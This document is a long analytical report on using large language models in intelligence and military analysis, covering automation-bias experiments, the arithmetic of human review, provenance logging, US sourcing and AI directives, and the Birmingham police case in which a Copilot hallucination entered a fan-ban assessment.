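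The cadets' advantage is encouraging, and it persisted when the researchers controlled for AI background and skill at the task. West Point teaches its students about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but the study can't show that this teaching caused the advantage. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets did. The experiment measured only errors of commission, because participants saw advice on every trial where they could revise their answer. An analyst reviewing a two-page assessment has more time than the cadets did, but also has to notice what is missing from it.

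### AI support under a 30-minute limit

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran an experiment much closer to an analyst's daily work. They recruited 30 German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence and analysed results from 29. Fourteen used deepCOM, a tool with AI search, automatic summaries and highlighting of names and places. The other fifteen used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search.

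Everyone had the same 50 news articles and had to brief a commander on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a rebel gas store. About a third of the articles mentioned the attack only in passing and another third were irrelevant, although all of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, and five minutes to rate how likely various statements were. Answers from seven experienced analysts served as the standard. These analysts did the same work without the AI functions or a time limit, and took nearly four hours on average.

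| Average result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions (higher is better) | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Distance from the experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Distance from the experts' confidence ratings (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The difference in the first row is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The second is of borderline statistical significance, and the third could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the clear gains came from factual questions, such as how many people the gas had injured. On questions that needed a longer argument, the AI group did not do significantly better.

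Two of the questions were traps, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many participants copied the wrong answers, which someone designing a review process would want to know. The experiment also tested students on a single scenario, and its scoring rewarded agreement with the experts, so it couldn't have shown that the AI group did better than the experts. One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The results are a good reason to give analysts such a tool when time is short, but they don't show how well people supervise it.

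### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

An analyst with AI can do better than an analyst alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on both comparisons, as they had in 2024. The figures below are differences in average performance, in standard deviations, and are positive when the human-AI combination did better.

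| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The new one covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 of those results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative.

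*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, people working with AI outperformed either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI (+0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). A likely reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor at spotting its mistakes, so they override too many correct answers. Recchia and colleagues add that the losses in 2024 came from tasks that required a decision, while people and AI creating content together tended to gain. Judging the likelihood of an attack is a decision task, so combining human and AI judgment is less promising there.

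Dividing the work between the person and the AI seems to help, since combinations that did so performed better in the new analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For Torvia, the AI could count vehicles and the analyst could weigh what they mean, instead of both doing everything and the analyst blending the results.

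The averages can't predict how any one agency will do. The results varied widely, and about 93% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because the researchers picked the winner after seeing the scores, while an agency has to choose beforehand. Even so, adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate.

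### A review that adds errors

Suppose a model drafts a long paper with 200 statements, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches and fixes 6 of the 10. But the reviewer also changes 5% of the 190 correct statements into wrong ones, perhaps by cutting the fuel order from twelve days to two because twelve sounded too long. The number of errors afterwards is

$$(10-6)+0.05\times 190=4+9.5=13.5$$

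The paper had 10 errors before the review and has about 13.5 after it. In general, if a draft has *N* statements and *E* of them are wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct statements, the review reduces the number of errors only if

$$cE> f(N-E)$$

For this draft, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 6 in 190, or about 3.2%. A reviewer who still spoils 5% would have to catch more than 95% of the errors to improve the draft.

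The same reviewer can be useful with a poor model and harmful with a good one:

| Wrong statements in the draft | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct statements the reviewer spoils | Errors after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

Review breaks even when about 15 of 200 statements are wrong. An agency that upgrades its model but keeps its old review process could pass that point without noticing, because reviewers see the errors they fix but not the ones they introduce.

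Adding a second reviewer who works the same way as the first doesn't help. If a colleague reviews the 13.5 errors and 186.5 correct statements with the same habits, about 14.7 errors remain. It works much better if the first reviewer only marks doubtful statements and the colleague checks each one against the original report. The first reviewer would mark about 16 statements, of which 6 are wrong and 9.5 are correct. If the colleague decides correctly 90% of the time, about 5.6 errors remain: 4 that the first reviewer didn't mark, 0.6 that the colleague wrongly clears, and about 1 that the colleague introduces by changing a correct statement. The colleague also checks only 16 statements instead of 200.

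A count of errors doesn't show how serious each one is. A reviewer who removes an invented field hospital but garbles nine background details may still improve the draft, because the hospital could change the key judgement. An agency should therefore record which errors its reviewers catch and introduce, as well as how many.

### Three questions that nobody has answered

Palmieri and colleagues conclude from their survey that human oversight is the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI for open-source intelligence. By their count, researchers had proposed some form of oversight in five of nine areas of work and had fully evaluated it in none. They leave three questions open:

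- When does human review catch AI errors, and when does it merely approve them?
- How familiar with LLMs must someone be to oversee one properly?
- How do the quality of oversight, the time taken and the accuracy of the work change as an AI goes from co-pilot to working under supervision to working alone?

The only direct evidence they found on the first question is the experiment in which ten cybersecurity professionals accepted fake reports about as often as real ones. They call for studies with at least 30 participants that measure whether analysts notice invented claims, planted material and biased framing. They recommend the co-pilot arrangement but acknowledge that they infer its value from indirect evidence. Agencies may have run secret tests of their own, but outsiders can't rely on those.

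### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments show less over-reliance | Takes time, and people may cling to their first answer |
| Require a written justification | Indirect | Discourages corrections if only changes need a reason |
| Display the AI's uncertainty | Mixed | Misleads if the figure is wrong |
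| Plant errors to test reviewers | Useful for measurement, unproven as a cure | Planted errors may be too easy to find |
| Add a second reviewer | Mostly arithmetic | Both may miss the same errors or add new ones |

**Judging first** has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. This doesn't fully prevent deference, since all of the cadets and civilians answered first and some still followed wrong advice. For the Torvian assessment, the reviewer would read the five reports and write down a probability and the two strongest reasons for it before opening the draft. A reviewer can't do this with 5,000 reports, but could still do it with those that support the key judgement.

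**Written justification** has less evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, which favours making reviewers explain their decisions. But the labelling experiment suggests that requiring reasons only for changes would backfire, because it makes correcting the AI harder than agreeing with it. A fairer rule is to have reviewers write one line for each claim that supports the key judgement, whether they accept or change it, and cite the passage or image that settles the question.

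An explanation from the AI can't replace that line. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, while *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations made over-reliance worse. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people accept more answers will raise their scores when the AI is usually right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easy to check. An analyst can easily check "The images of 9 March show about 200 vehicles", but not a persuasive paragraph about Torvian strategy.

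Showing uncertainty about an adviser affects some people more than others. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Among the young civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the label made almost no difference. Responding to a warning helps only if the warning is correct, and here the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so heeding the label couldn't make anyone more accurate.

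Planting errors in a draft shows whether reviewers check it against the sources. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment that seems to have used LLMs as reviewers. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. If people behave similarly, an agency should worry less about whether its reviewers can recognise an error than about whether they open the source.

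But planted errors can make reviewers seem better than they are. Reviewers look harder when they know a draft may contain planted errors, and those errors may be more obvious than real ones. The agency should plant the kinds of error its own model makes, and use old cases so that no false statement can reach a minister. It also needs to plant many errors to measure the detection rate well. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, their true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, but if they catch 6 of 10, it could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

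A second reviewer is worth adding mainly if the two reviewers do different jobs. For example, the second could look only for omissions, without seeing the first reviewer's comments.

An agency that tests whether analysts judge old cases better before or after seeing the AI's output could use the same trial to study review. For each group, it would also record how many planted errors the analysts caught, how many correct statements they introduced errors into, and how many minutes they spent. With a few dozen analysts, this would do much to answer the first of the survey's three questions.

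## Recording the AI's part and answering for the result

After the review, somebody signs the assessment and answers for it. Suppose Torvia attacks on 2 April and the minister asks why the 12 March assessment said an attack was "unlikely". To answer, the analyst needs provenance, the record of where each statement came from and what people and software did to it.

### What the record should hold

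For the Torvian paper, the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and settings of the agency's chatbot, with the date and time |
| Prompts | The full text in order, including the agency's standing instructions to the model |
| Documents retrieved | The numbers of the five reports, and the passages the model received from each |
| Output | The whole draft as it first appeared |
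| Passages kept | The sentences on the fuel order and the vehicles; the analyst deleted the field hospital |
| Checks | A linguist compared "twelve days" with the recording; the analyst compared "about 200" with the image of 9 March |
| Not checked | The social media posts that the system rejected |
| Signatures | The analyst, the linguist, the reviewer and the manager |

Software can fill in the first four rows automatically. The passages the model received matter as much as the list of reports, because the search may not have retrieved the passage containing a report's source grade.

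The record should include the deleted reference to the field hospital, even though the minister never sees it. If analysts note why they cut each sentence, the agency gets a running count of how often its model makes things up in real work, which no published test can provide. If the linguist discovers in April that the supply officer said "two days", the agency can also use the record to find and correct every paper that used the wrong number.

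The AI's influence on the framing is the hardest thing to record. If the analyst took the order of the three explanations from the model's first summary, for example, a log won't show it unless the analyst writes it down. This part of the record comes closest to the "epistemic transparency" that Debora Pfaff calls for.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

An agency might hope to skip all this and simply run the prompt again when somebody asks. That rarely recovers what the analyst saw. The software picks words partly by chance, and one different word changes everything after it. Suppose that two runs with the same text so far choose the same token 99% of the time. The chance that they produce the same 300-token paragraph is

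$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

Switching off the randomness makes a model's answers more repeatable, but not completely so. A server handles many requests at once, and how it groups them can change the rounding in its arithmetic enough to alter which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Larger changes can occur because the supplier has updated the model, the agency has changed its standing instructions, or a search on 15 March finds reports that didn't exist on 11 March. Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the answer, so a prompt copied without them is incomplete.

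Running the prompt again is a useful test of whether a claim is stable, but only the saved output is adequate evidence of what the analyst read.

### Whether an AI's answer can be a source

On 2 December 2024, the Director of National Intelligence's office signed ICS 206-01, a new standard for how American intelligence analysts cite open sources, which covers AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source analysts, it was the first version to set citation rules for generative AI. The standard treats an AI tool as a source and requires the analyst to give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed.

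Babel Street, a company that sells open-source intelligence tools, offers a sample description for such a citation. It names the platform and quotes the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The description shows how the text was produced, but a reader would still need the magazine article to check whether a sentence about Beijing is true.

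Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source. It likens the model's training data to the source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's record, and its known failures to the source's limitations. The comparison is a good reminder to describe a tool's weaknesses, but training data is a poor match for access. A human source may have stood outside the rail yard at Dresk, while a model was trained on text, some of it perhaps written by people who stood there, and its developer seldom publishes a list of that text.

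A workable rule depends on what the AI did:

- **It summarised or drafted from reports.** The analyst cites the reports. The AI is part of the method, and citing it as well would make one report look like two.
- **It produced a finding that no document contains**, such as a vehicle count or a sorting of 5,000 posts. The analyst cites the AI run, with the version, the settings and the tool's measured error rate.
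- **It answered from memory.** The answer is a lead to follow up. If nobody can find the fact anywhere else, it stays out of the paper.

An endnote that reads "AI summary of Torvian reporting, 11 March" is therefore nearly worthless. A useful one would give the number and paragraph of the human source's report, the fact that the source heard the information from a relative, and the date the analyst checked the sentence against the original.

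### American sourcing rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the general rules for citing sources in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Directive 206. Analysts must add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote should point to "the most original source that presents the relevant information" in a usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

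Directive 206 dates from 2015 and doesn't mention AI, but some of it fits AI well. If a source can change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. One of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session, though ODNI presumably meant chats between people. For a paper like the Torvian one, the retention period could be too short. Where a judgement has a stated time horizon, the agency keeps the source material for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Read literally, that rule could let an agency discard the material behind a 60-day judgement after 60 days, before any inquiry had started.

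The directive also doesn't require analysts to disclose an AI that shaped the argument without supplying a fact, because its endnotes attach to sources. ODNI's *ICD 203*, which sets the wider analytic standards, has analysts identify the methods behind a judgement as well as the sources. An analyst could reasonably read "methods" to include a model that chose which posts to show them.

### The directive on AI

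ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, is the most specific rule on human responsibility. Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, and ODNI later kept it with technical amendments. Under the directive, staff at all the intelligence agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI, and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate.

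Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when data is "produced or substantially influenced" by their AI. An agency can omit this notice to protect its operations, sources, methods or security. Agencies must also be able to audit their AI and do so periodically, list each model in a central registry, and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable.

These duties are sensible but loosely specified. ODNI doesn't define "substantially influenced", so two agencies could label the Torvian paper differently. The analyst must be able to reject the AI's findings, but the directive doesn't require them to check any. An analyst with 20 minutes and no access to the original reports would have no grounds for rejecting a sentence, even though they are allowed to.

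Directive 505 also exempts AI that anyone can use for free from everything except its section on risk management, provided the agency hasn't modified the AI and uses it lawfully on the same terms as the public. An analyst who looks up a background fact with a free chatbot is therefore exempt from most of these duties, including the duty to tell the reader that AI was used.

### The White House memorandum of June 2026

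The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly intended to speed up the use of AI in national security. It provides that "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command, but only for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A wrong statement about a field hospital would breach none of these. The memorandum separately requires agencies to make sure their systems are reliable, but it does not require individual analysts to check the output.

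The memorandum rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which leaves the status of Directive 505 unclear. ODNI wrote the directive partly to carry out Biden's memorandum, but also based it on statutes and an older executive order, so its duties on human responsibility probably survive. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes it. However, its impact assessments and minimum risk practices refer to documents that no longer apply, and the whole directive could be read as "associated guidance". Congress separately requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain AI policies that deal with documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

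A new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and agencies must then update their own rules to match it. Until an agency does so, its analysts may be working under a directive that refers them to cancelled documents.

Critics disagree about how much has changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, is more positive. Horowitz, who also worked on the automation-bias experiments, sees more continuity than change and thinks that keeping people accountable is the right approach, but he doubts whether this administration will apply it. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible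 AI officer, points out that a standard is only useful if there is a good way to verify that it has been met. The same problem affects analysts, because making them responsible for an error doesn't give them a way to find it.

### Britain and NATO

Britain doesn't seem to have published an equivalent of Directive 505 for its intelligence agencies. Under its published guidance on probability and confidence, analysts should explain the basis of a judgement, which leaves room to mention AI. The officials Hughes and colleagues interviewed thought a general note that AI had played a part was usually enough. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and for traceability, but they are a sentence or so each and leave the details to member states. An allied officer who receives a Torvian assessment without an AI label may therefore be unable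 to tell whether analysts used no AI or used it without having to disclose it.

### The match that never took place

The best-documented case of AI error in an official assessment comes from the police. On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in football's Europa League. Maccabi's fans could not attend. A safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports events, had recommended giving them no tickets, relying mainly on West Midlands Police.

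The force at first planned to host the fans, although it had intelligence in early September that some local people meant to "arm themselves". On 1 October a chief inspector held a video call with Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After that call and after reading official Dutch reports, the force changed its position. It briefed the advisory group on 7 October. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and on 10 October the operation's gold commander, who sets its strategy, sent a letter. On 16 October the group decided not to allow away fans.

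Ministers objected in public, so the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". For this meeting the silver commander, who plans the operation, wrote a longer report. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary from the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in it:

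| Statement in the report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
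| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Apparently a pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

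The seventh statement turns the victim into the attacker. All the errors about Amsterdam make the fans look worse or the disorder bigger.

### Three accounts of one search

On 1 December, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He put it down to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026), he said instead that an officer had found nothing in the usual football database and had googled it. He told them, "We do not use AI." The committee's chair asked whether it had been the AI function on Google, and he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, added that "AI was not used".

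Meanwhile, someone in the force had explicitly told the inspectors that the match was a hallucination from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Guildford wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct the record and apologise. Cooke's letter followed two days later.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (February 2026) concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs, because nobody had told him. But colleagues in the force had known by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" about a question they had already asked. They also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not initially know about it.

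Guildford has since left his post. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, announced that it had notified him, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. The notifications are not findings against any of them.

### Where a check would have caught it

The false match passed through at least seven points where somebody could have stopped it.

| Step | What happened | A check that would have worked |
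|---|---|---|
| Database search | The national football system held nothing on Maccabi in Britain | Report that it had no recorded incidents |
| Copilot's answer | It supplied an opponent, a competition and a date | Look up the date in a fixture list |
| Early planning meeting | Officers heard the result | Ask where it came from |
| Writing the report | Some material bypassed the force's intelligence unit | Have the unit validate each item |
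| Approval | The most senior level of the force approved the report | Open the original source for a few claims |
| Advisory group | Members accepted what the police gave them | Ask for a source for each incident |
| Evidence to MPs | The chief constable gave two wrong explanations | Ask the officer which tool they used, and look at the screen |

The first row is the most instructive. Maccabi had played in Britain before, against Chelsea, and the database was empty because nobody had recorded any trouble. Paul Kohler, an MP, put it to Guildford that the empty result was itself the answer. The force treated it as a gap and looked for something to fill it. An analyst who asks a model about the clouded part of Dresk makes the same mistake.

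The check in the second row would have taken about a minute. The third row is less certain because it depends on O'Hara's recollection that the search result reached the commanders' first planning meeting. If he is right, the invented match stayed in the force's material for weeks.

American rules might have helped at the fourth step. Having to cite the most original source in an endnote would have forced the writer to look for a match report, and none existed. Directive 505 would have helped less if the officer had used a free public version of Copilot, because it exempts such tools.

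### What Copilot did and what the force did

Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* attributes the decision to ban the fans to the AI error. The dates don't support that for the West Ham match, which appeared in the report for 24 October, eight days after the decision. The police did not mention the match at the meeting where the group decided on the ban. The reference to the match also didn't mention violence, so deleting it would have left the case for a ban unchanged.

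Copilot's other contributions may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it traced some of the questionable material in the letter of 10 October to an AI search. The group received that letter before making its decision. The oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. The committee doesn't identify which claims came from Copilot, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed to the ban.

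Much of what went wrong did not depend on AI. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", but the force's own notes put it at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers, they meant the number they understood was on duty in Paris for a match of Israel's national team. The chief inspector turned his handwritten notes of the call into an email, which he sent eight days later, and disposed of the notes. Nobody had recorded the call either, so the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said. The force did not consult local Jewish representatives before it made its recommendation. The only foreign police it spoke to were the Dutch, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. The Home Secretary named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where matches had gone more peacefully, in a statement reproduced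 by Westminster Brief.

Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. The Home Secretary told MPs that the force had sought only evidence for the ban it wanted. Cooke's account fits the facts better, because he also found that the force had at first genuinely tried to accommodate the fans. He found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent, and he called his views preliminary.

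Most likely, the force's bias determined which claims it accepted. Copilot supplied at least one false statement and probably several, and the force accepted them as readily as its own exaggerations. A better model would have kept out the false claim about the West Ham match, but not the force's exaggerated claim about 5,000 officers.

This case concerned police intelligence about a football match, and it became public for reasons that rarely apply to secret agencies. The advisory group recorded its meetings, someone leaked the report, the Dutch police could contradict it in a newspaper, and MPs could question the chief constable on camera. If an intelligence paper describing an invented field hospital had reached a minister, the paper, its sources and the inquiry would all be secret. The lack of known cases from intelligence agencies is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

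### How much to log

The case is a strong argument for automatic logging. A saved prompt would have settled in minutes what took two hearings, an inspection and a letter of correction. Nobody can predict which prompt will matter in an inquiry, and memories of a routine search fade quickly.

The time an analyst spends on recording depends on how much of it is automatic. In the earlier example, an analyst who needed one minute to check each of 50 claims saved 160 minutes by using a model. If they also spend a minute writing a note on every claim, the saving falls to 110 minutes. If they write notes only for the ten claims that support the key judgement, the saving is 150 minutes. Saving prompts and outputs automatically takes none of the analyst's time, so the agency can log everything and ask for written notes on only a few claims.

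Security is a bigger problem. A foreign spy who obtained a complete log of an agency's prompts would learn what the agency is watching and what it doesn't know. Under Directive 505, if an AI could reveal classified data it has processed, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A log of that output may then be classified too highly for some of the people who ought to audit it.

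Logging may also make analysts less candid. Good practice includes asking a model to argue that an attack is coming when nobody expects one, or asking it a basic question that an analyst would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Either could look bad if a manager or a committee read it out of context. Analysts who expect that may ask fewer such questions, or ask them on a tool that keeps no log. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. The officer in Birmingham may have kept quiet about Copilot for other reasons, but it is not easy to mention using AI in a force whose chief believes "we do not use AI".

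The best compromise is probably to log everything and restrict who can read it. Auditors could see random samples and the full record of any paper that turned out wrong, but managers would not be allowed to use prompts to appraise staff. An agency should also make it safe to report an AI mistake. Directive 505 already requires procedures for reporting misuse, with anonymous complaints where appropriate, but someone who has merely trusted a bad answer also needs to feel safe admitting it.

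### Who signs for what

A single signature at the bottom of the Torvian paper makes one person answer for work that several people did, some of which the signer had no means of checking. It would be fairer, and more useful to an inquiry, for each person to sign for the errors they could have caught:

- The linguist signs that the recording says "twelve days".
- The analyst signs that each claim behind the key judgement matches its original, and that the words "unlikely" and "moderate" are their own.
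- The reviewer signs that they read the five reports before the draft and looked for omissions.
- The manager signs that the record is complete and that the others had the time and access to do their checks.

The head of the service still answers to the minister for the whole paper, even when the signatures are divided. Dividing them gives the head someone to ask, which Guildford needed before he faced the committee. It also shows what part the manager played. If the analyst had 20 minutes to check 50 claims, the manager who set the deadline has to answer for the claims nobody checked.

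## Training analysts and officers to question AI

An analyst's signature on a paper means little unless the analyst knows how to question a model, and the officer who acts on the paper needs the same skill. Suppose the commander of an allied brigade near the Selland border reads in an AI-assisted briefing that about 200 armoured vehicles are at Dresk and that Torvia will attack within ten days. Whether the commander may treat either statement as known is a question of military epistemology, which concerns how armed forces decide what counts as knowledge, how they justify it and when they may act on it.

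### Knowing and acting

According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), armies have long reasoned about an enemy in two ways. Officers deduce what the enemy will do from its doctrine, and they generalise from its recent operations. Both methods depend on the past, so both can fail to anticipate an enemy who does something new.

Armies can also put too much trust in a number. In Vietnam, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the count to please their superiors. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. A model's estimate of "87% likely" could appeal to a headquarters because, like the body count, it is precise and easy to report.

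The commander can treat the vehicle count as known once someone has checked the image. Nobody can check the attack before it happens, but the commander can act without knowing. Suppose that moving the brigade forward costs *C*, that an attack without it there would cost *L*, and that the move would prevent the whole loss. If the probability of an attack is *p*, moving is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

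If moving does 5 units of harm and prevents a loss of 50 (invented figures), the commander should move whenever the probability of an attack, *p*, is above 10%, even though analysts may call an attack "unlikely" at that level. Bombing the rail yard might itself start a war. If the harm from bombing, including that risk, is 45, bombing makes sense only when *p* is above 90%. The same AI-supported conclusion can therefore justify one order and not another. The commander still has to decide whether to trust *p* at all.

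### The Hermes trial

In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) draw on an early planning trial to argue that officers need to rethink how they approach knowledge. The trial used Hermes, an experimental LLM that a volunteer team from the company Scale AI adapted for the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Students had to design peacetime activities across a whole region to deter an adversary. The team loaded Hermes with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, taught the students how to question it, and recorded what they asked.

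The students used it to explore trade links and elections, suggest hypotheses, and look up how the adversary employs its submarines. It was good on doctrine, but LLMs of the time tended to struggle with distances and counting. Jensen and Tadross conclude that using such tools well will require "revisiting how we approach epistemology". They want officers to turn their experience and doctrine into falsifiable hypotheses, then try to disprove them. They think this remains a human job, and that officers will need a new kind of intuition about when to trust a model and when to question it.

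The trial is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Jensen and Tadross call it a pilot, and Tadross worked for the company that built Hermes. They don't report whether the plans were better than plans made without Hermes, or how many of its errors the students caught. It is also doubtful that the profession needs a new approach to knowledge, because they recommend ordinary research method, which the officials who counted bodies in Vietnam needed just as much. That is not an objection to the advice itself, but the advice is easier to follow for a claim that one document can disprove, such as "the fuel is for those two brigades", than for a claim about what Torvia intends.

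In CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, Jensen has since proposed that army schools record students' plans and critiques and use the best of them to train AI agents. These agents would probably give better answers about land warfare than a general chatbot does. But they would be trained on work from the same schools that taught the officers, so an agent's agreement would be weaker evidence that an officer is right.

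### Pfaff's argument for fit

C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armies ask the wrong question when they ask only whether a model is reliable. (He works at the US Army War College and is not Debora Pfaff, who calls AI a co-author of analytic reasoning.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past accuracy is a good reason to trust a model that identifies tanks, because someone can look at the picture and retrain the model if it was wrong.
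2. Nobody can check a plan or a judgement of enemy intent in advance, and sometimes not afterwards either. A plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a coincidence.
3. A more reliable model can make its users less attentive and, over time, less skilled.
4. People, software and procedures produce a headquarters' understanding together, so the army should judge how well the whole arrangement fits its surroundings.

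He divides fit into three parts, which the brigade's staff could test like this:

| Kind of fit | What it covers | A test for Dresk |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system shows the relevant facts clearly and at a bearable cost in effort | Can the commander see that cloud hid a third of the site? |
| Inferential | Whether people and machine together produce plausible explanations that suit the context | Does the explanation account for the cancelled leave and the missing field hospital? |
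| Adaptive | Whether decisions come in time and new evidence changes the picture | If a field hospital appears on 15 March, how many hours pass before the judgement changes? |

In *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a model flags armoured vehicles that are too scattered for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden asset, such as air defence, and search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit each possibility. They are using abductive reasoning, inferring the explanation that best accounts for the evidence.

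The distinction between outputs that can and can't be verified is less sharp than Pfaff suggests. An agency can't verify a single forecast of an attack in advance, but it can score a hundred forecasts afterwards, as the forecasting contests do. Reliability is therefore useful evidence for some judgements about the future. His point holds better for plans, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have achieved.

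Plausibility is also a weak test of an LLM's output, because an LLM can write a plausible explanation of almost anything and a good deception is designed to be plausible. Learning from feedback also takes repetition. Pfaff remarks that predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase, but an army that misses one invasion may not get another try.

In his third step, he cites the view that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. If 10% of one model's statements are wrong and an alert reviewer catches 60% of those errors, 4% of its statements are still wrong after review. If a better model gets 1% wrong and its bored reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% are still wrong. The better model is then more dangerous only if its remaining errors do more than five times as much harm on average. That could happen if, for instance, the reviewer has stopped checking the key judgement,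 but it isn't the normal case.

Fit is most useful when assessed in addition to reliability. The commander can use a system's record on similar questions to judge how far to trust its 30% estimate, and the three tests to judge whether this staff would notice in time if the estimate were wrong.

### What happened when officers used LLMs

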